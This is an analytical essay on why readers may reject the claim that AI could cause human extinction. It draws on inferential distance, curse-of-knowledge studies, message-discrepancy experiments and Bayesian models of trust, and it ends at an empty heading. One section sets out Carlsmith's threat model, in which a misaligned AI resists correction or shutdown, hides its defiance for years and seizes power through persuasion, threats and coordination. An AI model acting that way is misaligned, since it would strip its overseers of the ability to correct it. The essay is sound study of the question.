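# Inferential distance and the public case for existential risk from AI: why readers may reject the claim before weighing the evidence

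## What inferential distance is, and what the AI extinction claim asks of a reader

Inferential distance is the number of concepts and steps of argument between what an audience already believes and what a speaker wants it to conclude. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on human reasoning and the dangers of AI, gave the idea its best-known statement in his October 2007 essay *Expecting Short Inferential Distances*. The glossary of LessWrong, the web forum that grew up around his essays, illustrates the idea with evolution. A biologist could explain the evidence for evolution to a physicist who had never heard of the theory, because the physicist already knows what counts as evidence and why scientists prefer simple explanations. The biologist would have to start further back with a listener who has no background in science, explaining what evidence is and why some kinds count for more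 than others, and would probably not get to the fossils in a short conversation.

The extinction claim is that advanced AI could cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human control. It is the gravest version of existential risk from AI, which means a risk of extinction or of a permanent and severe loss of humanity's prospects. The claim is far from what most people already believe, and some readers reject it without looking at the support for it. People who believe the claim may attribute this to inferential distance, because those readers haven't heard the steps of the argument. But the readers may be right to reject it quickly, since so many predictions of the end of the world have been wrong, or they may in fact have looked at the steps and found them weak.

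### Explaining only the last step

When Yudkowsky watches an explanation fail, he usually sees the explainer go back one step where two or more were necessary. His example is a biologist who defends evolution by calling it the simplest explanation. The phrase is persuasive to the biologist because of the history of physics from Newton to Einstein. Someone else may find it mildly interesting but of no obvious use for understanding office politics or fixing a car. To that listener, the biologist who relies on it so heavily seems infatuated with a pet idea, while the biologist decides that non-scientists are idiots.

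The listener wrongly assumes that good support would be visible at once, and so concludes that someone who says a strange thing without visible support is "a liar or an idiot", as Yudkowsky puts it, and that someone who also gets indignant at disbelief is crazy. He adds two complications that matter for anyone arguing about AI. A speaker can lose an audience just by visibly relying more heavily on an argument than the audience thinks is justified. Warning people that the argument is long and that they lack the background doesn't help either, because it sounds condescending. The remaining option is to start from something the audience accepts and build from there, which works only if the audience keeps listening.

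Yudkowsky explains this behavior by saying that humans evolved in bands of at most 200 people, without writing, where everybody had the same background knowledge. Someone who found a new oasis had to say where it was, but never had to explain what an oasis is or why water is good to drink. In such a band, a claim without obvious support really was a sign of a liar or a fool, and people still treat it as one even though they no longer all have the same background knowledge.

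This evolutionary explanation is a conjecture. He offers no anthropological evidence for it, and other explanations fit the same behaviour. A person could, for example, learn to distrust startling, unsupported claims from a few years of advertising and chain letters. The observation that explainers skip steps and listeners distrust such claims doesn't depend on the conjecture, but its two halves need separate evidence. The listener's half depends on how much trust a speaker loses by saying something surprising, and on the largely involuntary check that readers make of a sentence against what they already believe. Psychologists have studied the speaker's half under another name.

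People who know something find it hard to imagine not knowing it, a problem called the curse of knowledge. Academy 4SC's teaching page *Curse of Knowledge* credits the term to a 1989 article by the economists Colin Camerer, George Loewenstein and Martin Weber. The famous demonstration is in Elizabeth Newton's 1990 Stanford dissertation, *The rocky road from actions to intentions*. Newton asked some people to tap out the rhythm of a well-known song, such as "Happy Birthday", on a table, and asked others to name the song. According to Heath and Heath's *The Curse of Knowledge* (2006), listeners recognised three of the 120 songs tapped, or 2.5%, though the tappers had predicted 50%. Tappers can't help hearing the tune in their heads as they tap, but listeners hear only the taps.

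Bernstein, Wilson and colleagues (2012), in *Auditory hindsight bias*, describe the study as well cited but unpublished. Their own peer-reviewed experiments are stronger evidence. They muffled recordings of common words until few people could make them out. In the first experiment, 78 students tried to identify some of the muffled words without help. For other words, they heard the clear version before the muffled one, then estimated how many of their peers would recognise the muffled word without hearing the clear version first. They estimated 54%, but the actual rate was 19%. The gap was wider for whole sentences, where they estimated 57% and the actual rate was 5.5%, even though anyone who identified three quarters of the words in order got credit.

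Bernstein and colleagues tested whether "about half" was simply what people say when they have no idea. They made the words easier, so that about half of listeners could identify them, and estimates rose to 78%. People were adjusting to the difficulty of the task but still overestimating how many listeners could identify the words.

Knowing about the bias doesn't seem to prevent it. In another of these experiments, the estimators first read a description of the bias and a request to avoid it, and they still guessed 48% when the true figure was 9%. The groups were tiny (seven estimators, ten listeners), so this result is weak evidence by itself, but Damen, van der Wijst and colleagues (2020) also found that drawing people's attention to another person's perspective did not reduce how far they projected their own knowledge onto that person. However, Bernstein and colleagues cite other work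 in which taking someone else's perspective did help. They also say that feedback from the listener can help. A teacher gets some feedback from a class, but someone writing a book or an open letter gets hardly any until it is too late to change the text.

These results may not carry over fully to AI, for two reasons. The participants knew one thing that their audience didn't, a word or a tune, and nobody in these experiments led an audience through several unfamiliar ideas in a row. The error seems unlikely to shrink when the audience is missing more ideas, but that is an inference. More importantly, a tapper does have a tune in mind, and everyone agrees on what it was once she names it. People dispute whether those who warn of extinction have a sound argument, so an audience's failure to follow the argument is no evidence that it is sound.

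### The steps of the extinction claim

The claim rests on an argument that someone new to the field can follow, given time. Joseph Carlsmith set out one of the most careful versions in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), while working at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. In plain terms, the argument runs roughly as follows.

1. **AI systems may come to surpass people at the kinds of thinking that confer power**, such as science, strategy, engineering and persuasion. Human brains work under tight limits. A brain has to fit inside a skull and run on about 20 watts, and its neurons fire at most some hundreds of times a second, while a computer's clock ticks about ten million times faster. Writers on the subject often speak of superintelligence, an AI system that far exceeds humans in nearly all intellectual work, but Carlsmith's argument needs less than that: systems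 that beat the best humans at *some* tasks that bring significant power.
2. **Engineers train these systems; they don't write them line by line.** Training is an automated search for a system that scores well on some measure of its behaviour. The developers choose the measure and can watch the behaviour. They do not directly choose, or fully understand, what the resulting system aims at.
3. **Its aims may therefore differ from the ones its makers wanted.** An aim that happened to produce good scores in training can come apart from the intended aim somewhere else. The usual word for this is misalignment.
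4. **A system with the wrong aims may resist correction.** This takes no hatred of humans. If a system makes plans and understands its situation, then for a great many aims it will do better if nobody switches it off or alters it, and better still with more money, computing power and influence. Carlsmith compares nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but isn't *trying* to stay where it is.
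5. **People may lose control for good.** Carlsmith's list of possible means includes paying people, persuading or threatening them, developing new technology, and coordinating among many copies of one system, as well as quite peaceful ones such as selling useful services. A system with long-term aims might also behave well for years after release, because open defiance would not yet be worth the risk.

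A reader who thinks of software as a list of instructions is likely to have trouble with step 2. Without it, step 3 sounds silly, because the reader will wonder why anyone would program a computer to want such a thing. A reader who has steps 1 to 3 but not step 4 will ask why nobody switches the machine off. A headline about extinction gives only step 5, so it explains only the last step of the argument.

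A popular short cut is an analogy with apes. It holds that humans now control the fate of chimpanzees because humans are more intelligent, so humans should think twice before building something more intelligent than themselves. The analogy skips nearly everything above, and Carlsmith himself calls it suggestive but far from airtight. Chimpanzees are much cleverer than mice, yet they never controlled the fate of mice. More importantly, chimpanzees had no say in how humans came about, whereas humans will control much of the process that produces AI. Short cuts like this reduce the inferential distance by leaving out the steps that an intelligent sceptic would want to examine.

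The number five is a choice. Carlsmith divides his argument into six premises in the body of his report and three in an appendix. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (2023) divides a closely related argument differently, with a separate claim that some systems will know that they are AI systems and whether they are still in training. Inferential distance is therefore a poor measure of how far an audience is from a claim, though it is good for judging whether one audience is further away than another.

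### Modest doubts, multiplied

Carlsmith put a probability on each of his six premises, all concerning the period up to 2070. Each probability assumes that all the earlier premises are true. The premises concern AI systems that make plans in pursuit of objectives, understand how gaining power over people would affect those plans, and perform at a high level on tasks that bring power.

| Premise | Carlsmith's probability | Running product |
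|---|---|---|
| 1. Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would, yet still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some systems in use seek power in ways that do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
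| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

These numbers reflect ordinary doubts. On premise 2, collections of narrow, specialised programs may handle most tasks, so that nobody needs a system that plans. On premise 3, training hard against every visible sign of power-seeking may prevent much of it, and default forms of testing may catch much of the rest. On premise 5, a trillion dollars of damage is about six Hurricane Katrinas, which is far short of the end of human control. Carlsmith gives each premise a probability of at least 40%, but their combined probability is about 5%.

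In a long argument, a reader can consistently find every step more likely than not and still think the conclusion very improbable. Someone who puts 80% on each of six conditional steps should put about 26% on the conclusion, and at 60% a step the figure falls just below 5%. Length makes an argument harder to explain, and when the steps are in real doubt, it also makes the conclusion less likely. A sceptic who says "too many things would have to go wrong" therefore has a reason for doubt that more patient explanation may not remove.

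Carlsmith calls even a 5% risk "disturbingly substantive", and few people would board an aircraft with a 5% chance of crashing. He doesn't defend the exact figure. Low and high guesses for the premises moved the total between about 1% and 40%, and his own central estimate varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. In May 2022 he added a note saying that his estimate had risen above 10%. Moderate changes to the premises are enough to produce a figure that high. If premises 3, 4 and 5 rise from 40%, 65% and 40% to 60%, 80% and 60%, and the others stay the same, the product is 14%.

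Multiplying the probabilities of several premises can give too low an estimate, an error critics call the multiple-stage (or multi-stage) fallacy. The multiplication itself is sound: the probability that six things are all true equals the probability of the first, times that of the second given the first, and so on, however much the steps depend on one another. The error comes from the numbers people supply. The probability for premise 5 applies to a world where misaligned systems are already in use and have already done a trillion dollars of damage despite whatever warnings came first. Someone who bases the estimate on the present world instead will answer too low. People also hesitate to write down 98 or 99%, so dividing an argument into more premises tends to lower the final probability even when the facts haven't changed. Carlsmith lists both problems. As a check, he tried his three-premise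 version, with probabilities of 65, 35 and 20%, and again got about 5%, though he concedes that by then he had grown used to his earlier numbers.

Nate Soares (2021), in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, scored the same three premises at 85, 95 and 95%, for a total of 77%. He thought even this was a little low, partly because he suspected himself of the fallacy. The format can't explain the gap between 5% and 77%, since both men scored the same premises, and Soares agrees that the gap comes from a disagreement about the world. He expects the abilities of AI systems to come in jumps, so that a system that can't quite design a catastrophic technology is followed by one that can. Carlsmith replies that the first aeroplanes flew only a few hundred feet, and it took much more work before any crossed the Atlantic. If he is right on that point, people will have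 a series of smaller failures to learn from, and premise 5 looks much weaker.

The remaining objection is that catastrophe may come about in more than one way. Carlsmith accepts this and treats his product as a lower bound, since a catastrophe could happen even if one of his premises were false (somebody might release a dangerous system by accident, for instance). The EA Forum's *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* contrasts Carlsmith's model, in which all six conditions must hold, with Soares's argument elsewhere that any one of several conditions would be enough. If any one of five independent routes would lead to catastrophe, and each has a 5% chance, the total risk is about 23%. *Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* reverses the question, asking what it would take to reach a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely. If that requires six things to go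 right, at 80% each, the chance of safety is about 26%.

Whoever has to split their claim into a list of premises is at a disadvantage, because multiplying the probabilities together lowers the total, and readers would do well to notice who chose the list. Such lists are still worth making. As Carlsmith replied in the discussion of his *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* (2021), declining to split a claim can hide how many things would have to be true at once. The premises seem most useful for finding where two people disagree, and the final probability is the least reliable part of the exercise.

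Carlsmith also reports a doubt that isn't about any particular premise. The whole picture feels to him like one very specific way things could go, and he suspects that visions of the future like this are generally wrong, often for reasons nobody discussed at the time. He adds that most of the people he talks to about it already share his concern, which could bias him in ways he can't easily correct. He tried to account for this in his estimates. A reader who dismisses the extinction claim on first hearing it may be acting on much the same doubt, without knowing the arguments in the rest of the report.

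### Four responses that look alike from outside

People who hear the extinction claim and carry on as before do so for different reasons. Many are **not reading** the argument for it; they skip the article or never buy the book. Competition for attention is enough to explain this, and inferential distance explains little, because people can't find an argument too far from what they already believe if they never encounter it.

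**Rejecting on sight** is the response Yudkowsky describes. The reader sees the conclusion, judges it absurd or its author a crank, and stops before the reasons. Inferential distance is a natural explanation, but a low opinion of doomsday predictions in general would produce the same behaviour in someone who could have followed every step. A quick judgement isn't necessarily a bad one. Rejecting on sight can also lead to not reading, since a person who rejects a title is unlikely to open the book, and we can't tell from sales figures which of the two happened.

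**Reading and disagreeing** means going through the steps and finding one or more of them weak. Carlsmith and Soares both know the argument thoroughly, yet their totals differ by a factor of about fifteen, which shows how much room there is for disagreement. It would be a mistake to explain such a gap by distance in the ordinary sense. Believers will always be tempted to do so, because they can say of any critic, "they haven't understood it yet."

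**Agreeing without acting** is easy to overlook because in a survey it counts as success. A person may accept that the risk is real, even put it at 5 or 10%, and still not change their vote, donations or job. They may see nothing useful to do, or have more immediate worries. Carlsmith leaves what to do about the risk as a further question. Explaining the steps again won't help, since the person already accepts them.

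An opinion poll on how likely AI is to cause human extinction doesn't distinguish someone who dismissed the question without considering it from someone who worked through all six premises, if both answer "very unlikely". To tell them apart, researchers could, for example, ask respondents for their reasons, check whether they read the message, or ask them the same question before and after they see an argument.

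## The sleep experiment of 1966: how belief change depends on how extreme a message is

Psychologists have long measured persuasion by asking people the same question before and after a message. In 1966, Stephen Bochner and Chester Insko published one of the best-known experiments of this kind, a study about sleep titled *Communicator Discrepancy, Source Credibility, and Opinion Change*. They studied message discrepancy, the gap between the position a message argues for and the position its receiver starts from. A claim that is many inferential steps from what people believe often has a conclusion far from their own view too, so the experiment may help explain why some readers reject the extinction claim.

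Holmes (1976) describes the procedure in *The effects of amount of prior information, source expertise, and source discrepancy*. Participants first estimated how many hours of sleep the average young adult needs. They then read a text that argued for a particular number of hours, and estimated again. The recommendations ranged from eight hours a night, which few people would find odd, down to zero. The text came from a highly credible source for some participants and from a source of medium credibility for others.

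With the highly credible source, opinion change rose steadily as the recommendation became more extreme. With the source of medium credibility, it rose and then fell, so a moderately extreme text changed opinions more than a very extreme one. Whichever source the text came from, participants thought worse of it the further it was from their own view, so thinking poorly of a text evidently doesn't stop people from moving towards it.

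Even the highly credible source may have had a limit. According to Nemecek (1985), in *The Effect of Disconfirmation and Discrepancy on Attitude Change*, opinion change also dropped sharply when this source recommended zero hours of sleep, though the drop doesn't appear to have been statistically significant. This is at most weak support for Bochner and Insko, who had predicted such a drop and thought earlier experimenters had missed it because their messages were never extreme enough.

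The text recommending zero hours of sleep was wrong, so the participants who dismissed it were right to, and anyone who moved towards it because of an impressive source made a mistake. Bochner and Insko measured how far people changed their beliefs, which doesn't tell us how far they should have changed them.

### Why earlier results disagreed

Aronson, Turner and Carlsmith (1963), in *Communicator credibility and communication discrepancy as determinants of opinion change*, had already tried to explain conflicting results. (This is the psychologist Merrill Carlsmith, not the Joseph Carlsmith who wrote about power-seeking AI.) Hovland, Harvey and Sherif had found in 1957 that messages moderately different from a person's own view changed opinions most, while those very near to it or very far from it changed them little. Zimbardo found in 1960 that the biggest gaps produced the most change,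 but his participants believed that the opposing opinion came from a close friend.

Aronson and colleagues suspected that the source's credibility made the difference, so they varied it separately from discrepancy. Nemecek reports that a highly credible source produced more change at moderate discrepancies than at small ones, with no significant drop at large ones. With a moderately credible source, change rose and then fell as the discrepancy grew. Bochner and Insko's results three years later were similar, apart from the hint of a drop at zero hours.

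This explanation is a little too convenient. If opinion change keeps rising as messages get more extreme, its defenders can say that the messages weren't extreme enough, and if opinion change keeps falling, they can say that even the mildest message was too extreme. Ten years after the sleep experiment, Holmes wrote that researchers had not found the predicted pattern consistently, and that when they did, the leading theories often explained its details poorly.

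A rival explanation was that people may react to how far a message is from what they *expected that speaker to say*, rather than how far it is from their own opinion. Most experiments don't separate the two, because changing the message changes both distances. Walster, Aronson and Abrahams showed in 1966 that expectations matter. A convicted mobster was more persuasive when he argued for giving law enforcement more power, against his own interest. (A warning about AI from someone who sells AI might benefit in the same way, unless the audience takes it for advertising.) Nemecek separated the two distances in an experiment with 183 students. He had expected the distance from the students' own opinions to have no effect once expectations were held constant, but it still did.

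### Competing accounts of the downturn

Psychologists have offered several reasons why a very extreme message might change a reader's beliefs less than a moderate one. The reader may misperceive the message, think less of its author, or just give it less weight.

The misperception account comes from social judgment theory. Sherif, in *Some Needed Concepts in the Study of Social Attitudes*, objected to treating an attitude as a single point on a scale. A person will also accept a range of positions around the one they like best, which he called the latitude of acceptance. The positions they find objectionable make up the latitude of rejection. In the month before the 1956 American presidential election, Sherif and his collaborators showed 406 students nine statements, ranging from the claim that a Republican victory was absolutely essential to the same claim about a Democratic victory. Most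 students on either side objected to more statements than they accepted, but this tendency was much weaker among students near the middle.

Sherif argued that when a message falls near the latitude of acceptance, people see it as closer to their own view than it is, and it influences them more easily. He called this assimilation. A message far outside that latitude irritates people, and they see it as even more extreme than it is (contrast). He suspected that this was how some messages leave people more attached to their original view, which is known as a boomerang effect.

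According to dissonance theory, which Aronson and colleagues used, people find it uncomfortable to disagree with a credible source. To end the discomfort, they can change their own minds, try to change the speaker's, find other people who agree with them, or decide that the speaker isn't worth listening to. Someone reading alone can't argue with the author and may have nobody to discuss the text with, so they must often either change their mind or think less of the author. The second is easier when the author is only moderately credible.

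Information integration theory starts from the simpler idea that a person's new belief is a weighted average of the old belief and the message. If the weights never changed, doubling the gap between the old belief and the message would double the change in belief, and there would be no downturn. To account for the downturn, the theory adds the assumption that people give less weight to a message that is far from what they believe, because they attend to it less or because it conflicts with everything else they know. This is called discounting.

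None of these accounts requires the reader to think of a reason why the message is wrong. Another proposal is that extreme messages lose force because they provoke more counterarguments. Huang, Fink and Cai (2021), in *Psychological Discrepancy in Message-Induced Belief Change*, summarise two findings on this by Kaplowitz and Fink. In 1991 they found no relation between how discrepant a message was and how many counterarguments people produced. When they later gave people more time to think about their final position, more discrepant messages did provoke more counterarguments. With the extra time, people behaved less like readers who reject a claim on sight and more like readers who disagree after considering it. The number of counterarguments doesn't measure their quality.

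### The discounting model

In 1983 Fink, Kaplowitz and Bauer wrote the discounting idea as a formula:

R = (w0·s0 + w·d·s) / (w0 + w·d), with d = e^(−γψ)

- **s0** is the reader's position before the message, **s** is the position the message argues for, and **R** is the reader's position afterwards, all on the same scale.
- **w0** is the weight of the reader's initial belief, or how strongly the reader holds it.
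- **w** is the weight the message would have without any discounting.
- **ψ** (psi) is psychological discrepancy, meaning how far the message *feels* from the reader's own view.
- **γ** (gamma) is a positive number that sets how quickly the message loses weight as ψ grows.
- **d** is the share of the message's weight that remains. It equals 1 when ψ is zero and shrinks towards zero as ψ grows. The constant **e** is about 2.718.

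Suppose a reader thinks there is a 5% chance that AI will cause human extinction. The numbers here are invented, and for simplicity the two weights are equal, ψ is the gap in percentage points, and γ is 0.05. If a message puts the chance at 25%, the gap is 20 points, so d is e^(−1), or about 0.37. The reader's new position is (5 + 0.37 × 25) / 1.37, or about 10.4%, so the reader moves 5.4 points. If the message puts the chance at 95%, d is about 0.011, and the reader moves about 1 point.

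| The message puts the chance at | Movement with no discounting | Movement with γ = 0.01 | Movement with γ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.5 points | 2.4 points | 2.2 points |
| 25% | 10 points | 9 points | 5.4 points |
| 50% | 22.5 points | 17.5 points | 4.3 points |
| 75% | 35 points | 23 points | 2 points |
| 95% | 45 points | 26 points | 1 point |

A more extreme message is further from the reader's current belief but gets less weight, and γ determines which effect is larger. With equal weights, the most effective gap is about 1.28 divided by γ. When γ is 0.05, that is about 26 points, so the message that moves this reader most would put the chance at about 31%. When γ is 0.01, the most effective gap would be 128 points, which is more than a 100-point scale allows, so every increase in the message's number moves the reader further. The steady rise in belief change for Bochner and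 Insko's highly credible source could likewise be part of a curve that peaks near the end of the scale or beyond it.

In Laroche's earlier formula, γ depended on the source's credibility and on how little the topic involved the reader. Huang (2020) explains in *The Role of Psychological Discrepancy in Belief Change* that Fink, Kaplowitz and Bauer instead expected low credibility and weak arguments to make a message feel more discrepant, which increases ψ. In both accounts, readers give the same claim more weight when they trust the speaker.

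The model describes how far one reader moves, but researchers usually estimate it from groups, and a group average can hide what individuals do. Holmes tested a closely related model for beliefs expressed as probabilities. In that model, a person accepts a claim with probability e^(−D/f), where D is the gap between the person's probability and the one claimed, and f covers whatever makes acceptance easier, such as an expert source or a lack of earlier information. The predicted change is the probability of acceptance multiplied by D. The average movement of 1 point towards a message 90 points away could therefore mean that every reader moved by 1 point, or that one reader in 90 was completely convinced and the others ignored the message. The second result would be much better for a campaign looking for a few committed supporters.

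Holmes also describes a test by Ajzen and Sejwacz in which people estimated how likely various claims were, including that there is life on Jupiter. They then saw opinions from a NASA scientist, a science fiction writer and a New York bartender. People found an opinion less acceptable the further it was from their own, and the source's credibility made the most difference when the gap was large. This suggests that speakers depend more on credibility when their claim is extreme than when it is modest. Making an extreme claim may also reduce the speaker's credibility, an effect that later researchers have studied with a probability model of trust.

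### When an extreme message comes first

How extreme a message feels depends partly on what else the reader has in mind. In Huang's example, someone thinks $20 is a sensible donation to a charity, has a range of $10 to $50 in mind, and then gets a request for $100. If the fundraiser first mentions that donations so far have ranged from $10 to $500, the request should seem less outrageous, although it is still $80 more than the donor thought sensible.

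A later version of the discounting model includes this idea by setting ψ = kD/(U − L). Here D is the gap between the message and the reader's position, U and L are the highest and lowest positions the reader has in mind, and k is a constant. In the charity example, widening the range from $40 to $490 makes ψ about twelve times smaller.

Fink, Kaplowitz and Bauer had tested the effect of order in 1983 with messages about college tuition. Some participants read a message calling for a 15% increase, some read one calling for 50%, and others read two messages in one order or the other. A control group read none. The 15% message seemed less extreme to people who had already read the 50% one, and this order also changed beliefs more than the reverse order did. The discounting formula explained the results better than a plain weighted average. But the estimate of γ for people who read only one message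 was 0.004, with a standard error of 0.003, so the evidence for discounting in that group was weak. (These values come from a scale on which 100 meant a moderate difference, and can't be compared with the invented ones above.)

### The 2021 test

Huang and colleagues, including Fink, returned to the model with 448 online participants and a fictional armed bank robbery. Participants first read a guideline recommending 10 years in prison, which gave most of them a similar starting point. They then read the longest sentence anyone had supposedly received for this crime: 15, 30 or 50 years. Finally, they read that a judge had given this robber 15, 30 or 50 years, and gave the sentence they thought was right. The researchers randomly assigned participants to the nine combinations.

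As the judge's sentence became harsher, participants' answers first rose and then fell. A longer maximum sentence raised their answers, as the model predicts. Both effects were small. The judge's sentence accounted for about 5% of the variation in the final answers, and the stated maximum for about 3%. By comparison, the judge's sentence accounted for 21% of the variation in how different the decision felt from participants' own views. The average answer rose from 10.2 years to 14.3, but the median was still 10, so at least half of the participants finished at or below the guideline.

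There was almost no sign of the boomerang effect. Only 15 of the 448 participants moved away from the judge's sentence, and this was no more common among those who read the 50-year sentence. People mostly just gave the extreme message less weight.

Huang and colleagues compared four models of what goes on in the reader:

- In the original model, people understand the judge's position correctly but give it less weight when it feels extreme.
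- In the scale-value model, people give the judge full weight but perceive a position closer to their own.
- In the independent model, the formula is the same as in the scale-value model, but people perceive both the judge's position and its weight accurately.
- In the complex model, both the weight and the perceived position change.

The original model had the most support overall and fitted the final answers best, though the scale-value model was a close second. A separate analysis of how harsh the judge seemed favoured the complex model, but that result disappeared when the researchers put back the participants they had excluded. People gave the judge less weight when the gap was larger and when they had a narrower range of sentences in mind, but these two factors didn't combine as the formula for ψ requires. The evidence is better for the general shape of the curve than for the exact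 equations.

### What does not carry over to the extinction claim

Holmes's own experiment is a good reason not to expect numbers from a study of sleep to apply to human extinction, because its results changed with the topic. He asked people to estimate the chance that a given high school student would get into a state university, or that a given French film would reach American cinemas, and then showed them other people's estimates. Discrepancy and the source's expertise affected belief change as he expected for students, but for films the effect of discrepancy was significantly weaker and expertise made no difference.

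More importantly, message discrepancy differs from inferential distance. Joseph Carlsmith and Nate Soares give very different estimates of the risk, but both know every step of the argument. Someone who has seen a few films but knows nothing about how engineers train AI systems might tell a pollster that the chance of extinction is 10%. A message arguing for 10% would have no discrepancy for that person, but every step of the argument would be new to them. Bochner and Insko's participants already knew what an hour of sleep was, so the experiment is evidence about how people respond to conclusions far from their own, but it provides very little evidence about how they respond to unfamiliar reasons.

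The participants also had good reason to reject the text from their own experience, since anyone who has stayed up all night knows roughly what zero hours of sleep would be like. Nobody has comparable experience of AI systems that surpass humans. A reader may therefore have less evidence with which to dispute or check an expert's warning, and may instead judge it by the poor record of doomsday predictions.

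The extinction claim is also hard to place on a single scale. A writer who says 10% may seem extreme to a reader who says 5%, though they are only five points apart, because the subject is everybody's death and the writer may want governments to halt a large industry. Setting ψ equal to the gap in points is therefore the least realistic part of the invented example. Small changes in belief can also matter more here. It hardly matters whether someone thinks people need 7 hours of sleep or 6.9, but a government that raised its estimate of the risk of extinction from 5% to 6% might have reason to spend much more on prevention. The model has no term for stakes, and it predicts beliefs rather than actions.

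Finally, the participants in these experiments were there to read what the researchers gave them. Someone who sees the title *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in a bookshop can walk past and never see a more moderate version of the claim. A campaigner who tries to use the effect of message order, by starting with the most frightening version so that a moderate one seems reasonable afterwards, may therefore lose readers before they reach the second message. The technique would also work just as well for a false claim, since a call for a 50% tuition increase is no evidence that 15% is right.

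## The source experiments of 2018: how a surprising claim lowers trust in the speaker

The discounting model takes a speaker's credibility as given, but a message can also change what people think of the speaker. In the sleep experiment, participants thought worse of a text the further it was from their own view. In Yudkowsky's explanation of why people reject strange claims, listeners also judge the speaker by the claim. In *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content* (2018), Collins, Hahn and colleagues tested whether people do this when they know almost nothing else about the speaker.

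### Expected and unexpected claims

Participants read short texts on six topics. In one, a man called Michael recommends a remedy for a severe cough. His claim was either expected (plenty to drink) or unexpected (valium), and the text described him as either a clinical nurse specialist or a drug addict. Each participant saw only one of the four combinations of claim and speaker, on every topic.

In one experiment, 99 people rated how convincing a claim was from 0 to 10, then learned who had made it and rated it again. In another, 131 people rated how reliable the speaker was, before and after learning what he claimed. The researchers then repeated both experiments, with 79 people in each, on Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs.

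| Average change, on a scale from 0 to 10 | First run | Repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in the claim, when the speaker was reliable | +1.84 | +2.23 |
| Belief in the claim, when the speaker was unreliable | −0.72 | −1.73 |
| Trust in the speaker, after an expected claim | +0.45 | +0.51 |
| Trust in the speaker, after an unexpected claim | −1.12 | −0.20 |

The result in the last row matters most for the extinction claim, but it is the only one that didn't clearly repeat. The plausible range for the −0.20 ran from −0.64 to +0.22, so we can't tell from the second run whether trust fell. One possible reason is that the unexpected claims weren't very unexpected. Before participants knew who was speaking, they rated these claims an average of 2.96 out of 10 in the first run and 4.31, close to the middle of the scale, in the second. A claim as startling as human extinction might lower trust in the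 speaker more, but the experiments didn't include anything like it.

In a final experiment, with 416 participants, the researchers didn't mention reliability. Participants imagined overhearing the speaker make an expected or an unexpected claim to someone else. The speaker then told them something neutral, for example that a new medicine called Fluentem can prevent heart attacks and strokes. People rated the neutral claim 0.64 points higher when the earlier claim was expected. Most of the difference seems to come from lost trust, because people who had heard no earlier claim gave ratings 0.56 points above those who had heard an unexpected one, and only 0.09 points below those who had heard an expected one. By the researchers' fairly strict standard, though, only the 0.64-point difference was clear.

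This is a problem for campaigners who hope opening with extinction will make a later, more modest claim seem reasonable, as in the tuition experiment. Proposing a 50% tuition increase may be greedy, but it doesn't require being wrong about any facts. If an audience finds a factual claim incredible, the speaker may lose the trust they need for the next one.

The speakers in these experiments gave no reasons for their claims. Collins and colleagues point out that the source matters much less when listeners can check the argument, as they can with a short logical proof. Inferential distance makes checking harder. A reader who can't follow how training might produce a system with the wrong aims has to trust the writer on that step, and may have just lost that trust on hearing the conclusion.

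### Revising belief and trust together

It may seem odd to move towards a claim while thinking less of the person who made it, but probability theory can require exactly that. The philosophers Bovens and Hartmann (2002), in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*, worked out how far a scientist should believe a reading from an instrument that may be broken, and the same reasoning applies to people. It needs three numbers:

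- **h** is the prior probability, meaning how likely the listener thought the claim was before hearing the speaker.
- **r** is source reliability, the probability, in the listener's eyes, that the speaker reports the truth.
- **a** is the chance that an unreliable speaker would make this claim anyway, whether or not it is true.

In this model, a reliable speaker is never wrong, and what an unreliable speaker says is unrelated to the truth. In *Formal models of source reliability*, Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn (2020) acknowledge that nobody actually talks at random, but they defend the assumption as a way to represent how little a listener knows about why an unreliable stranger says things. The model also assumes that the speaker's reliability doesn't depend on whether the claim is true.

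The listener can come to hear the claim in three ways. The claim may be true and the speaker reliable, which has probability hr. It may be true while the speaker is unreliable and happens to make it, which has probability h(1 − r)a. Or it may be false and an unreliable speaker makes it, which has probability (1 − h)(1 − r)a. These add up to hr + (1 − r)a. To find the new belief, divide the probability of the cases where the claim is true by this total. To find the new trust, divide the probability of the case where the speaker is reliable by the same total:

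belief = h(r + (1 − r)a) / (hr + (1 − r)a)

trust = hr / (hr + (1 − r)a)

Suppose a reader gives the extinction claim a 2% chance of being true, thinks there is a 70% chance that the speaker is reliable, and thinks an unreliable speaker has a 50% chance of making the claim, whether or not it is true. These numbers are invented. The model needs a claim that is either true or false, so the 2% is the reader's probability that the danger is serious, rather than the probability that humans will die out. In 1,000 such situations, the claim is true in 20. A reliable speaker makes it in 14 of those, and an unreliable one in 3. The claim is false in the other 980, and an unreliable speaker makes it in 147 of those. So the reader hears the claim 164 times. It is true in 17 of those cases, or about 10%, and the speaker is reliable in 14, or about 9%.

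The reader's belief in the claim has risen fivefold, from 2% to 10%, while their trust in the speaker has fallen from 70% to 9%. This is the correct response given those starting numbers, but from outside it looks like rejecting the claim on sight, because the reader still thinks the claim is very probably false and now thinks the speaker is very probably unreliable. Inferential distance doesn't explain this result, since the calculation would be the same for a reader who understood every word.

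According to the trust formula, trust falls whenever h is smaller than a. A low prior is therefore not enough to discredit a speaker. The reader must also think that an unreliable person would be fairly likely to say such a thing. With the same 2% and 70%, changing a gives:

| Chance that an unreliable speaker would say it anyway (a) | Belief afterwards | Trust afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7% | 5% |
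| 50% | 10% | 9% |
| 10% | 33% | 32% |
| 5% | 49% | 48% |
| 1% | 83% | 82% |

Trust goes up in the last row because almost nobody would say this without good grounds. Someone who loses a lot by warning about AI may belong near the bottom of the table, and someone who gains money or attention from it belongs near the top. Much of the public argument about AI warnings is over which row applies.

### Whether expert warnings are independent

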